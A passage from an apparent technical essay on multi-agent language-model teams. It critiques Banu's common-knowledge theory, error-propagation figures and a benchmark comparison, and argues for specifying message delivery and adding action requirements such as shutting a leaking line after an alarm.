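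Some of Banu's conclusions do not follow from the definitions. Banu says that agents with no connections to one another have "no path" to common knowledge, but any input that all of them observe, such as a shared set of instructions, is common knowledge. That input is the same in any two states that one of them cannot tell apart, so it is the same along every chain of such links. Banu also says that each round of messages between peers brings them closer to common knowledge, but as we have seen, they never get there if messages can go missing, and one round is enough if every broadcast arrives on time.

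The definitions also assume that the wiring is common knowledge among the agents, since it is the same in every state of the model. Real teams may not meet this assumption. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, for example, the agents' instructions described the shared store as a private workspace.

Banu also derives how errors spread. If three workers each make a mistake 10% of the time, the combined result contains a mistake 27.1% of the time. If a central reviewer catches half of the mistakes, this falls to 14.3%. The wiring lets the reviewer see the work, but the share of mistakes the reviewer catches depends on the model and its instructions. In the sepsis task, review by the project manager did not reliably help.

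Banu compares the theory with a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, who found that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in unconnected teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. The theory predicts that order, but both factors exceed the theorem's limit of 3 for teams of three agents, the size of most teams in the benchmark. Banu acknowledges that the benchmark measures a different quantity, so the comparison does not test the theorem.

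The connections between agents limit what they can know, and perfect reasoners would reach that limit. Language models may fall well short of it, and how far short depends on their instructions. Naming a safety lead didn't change the connections in the sepsis teams, but with Mythos Preview it increased the share of cases they caught by 78.9 percentage points.

### Specifying the messages and testing the models

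Developers have strong reasons to specify the software that carries messages between models. A model cannot reliably act on information that never reaches it, so delivery matters whichever model a team uses. A few types of message are enough to describe delivery, so the description is small enough for a model checker. A proof based on the assumption that the models may do anything the software permits also remains valid when a developer replaces the models.

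The objection is that many teams fail after their agents have received the information. In the number game, every agent saw every proposal. In the sepsis task, some agents saw the harm but did not act. A team with a perfect log could therefore satisfy the hazard requirement and still leave a leaking line open.

A designer can add a requirement on the action itself, such as "the line shuts within ten steps of an alarm". This is an ordinary trace property, so tests can measure how often a team meets it. When the team fails, the knowledge requirement helps locate the fault. If the agents have to act together and the leak was not common knowledge, the designer should first fix the messages. If the leak was common knowledge by the formula but the line stayed open, better delivery will not help, and the designer should find out what information the models used and which of them was supposed to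 act.
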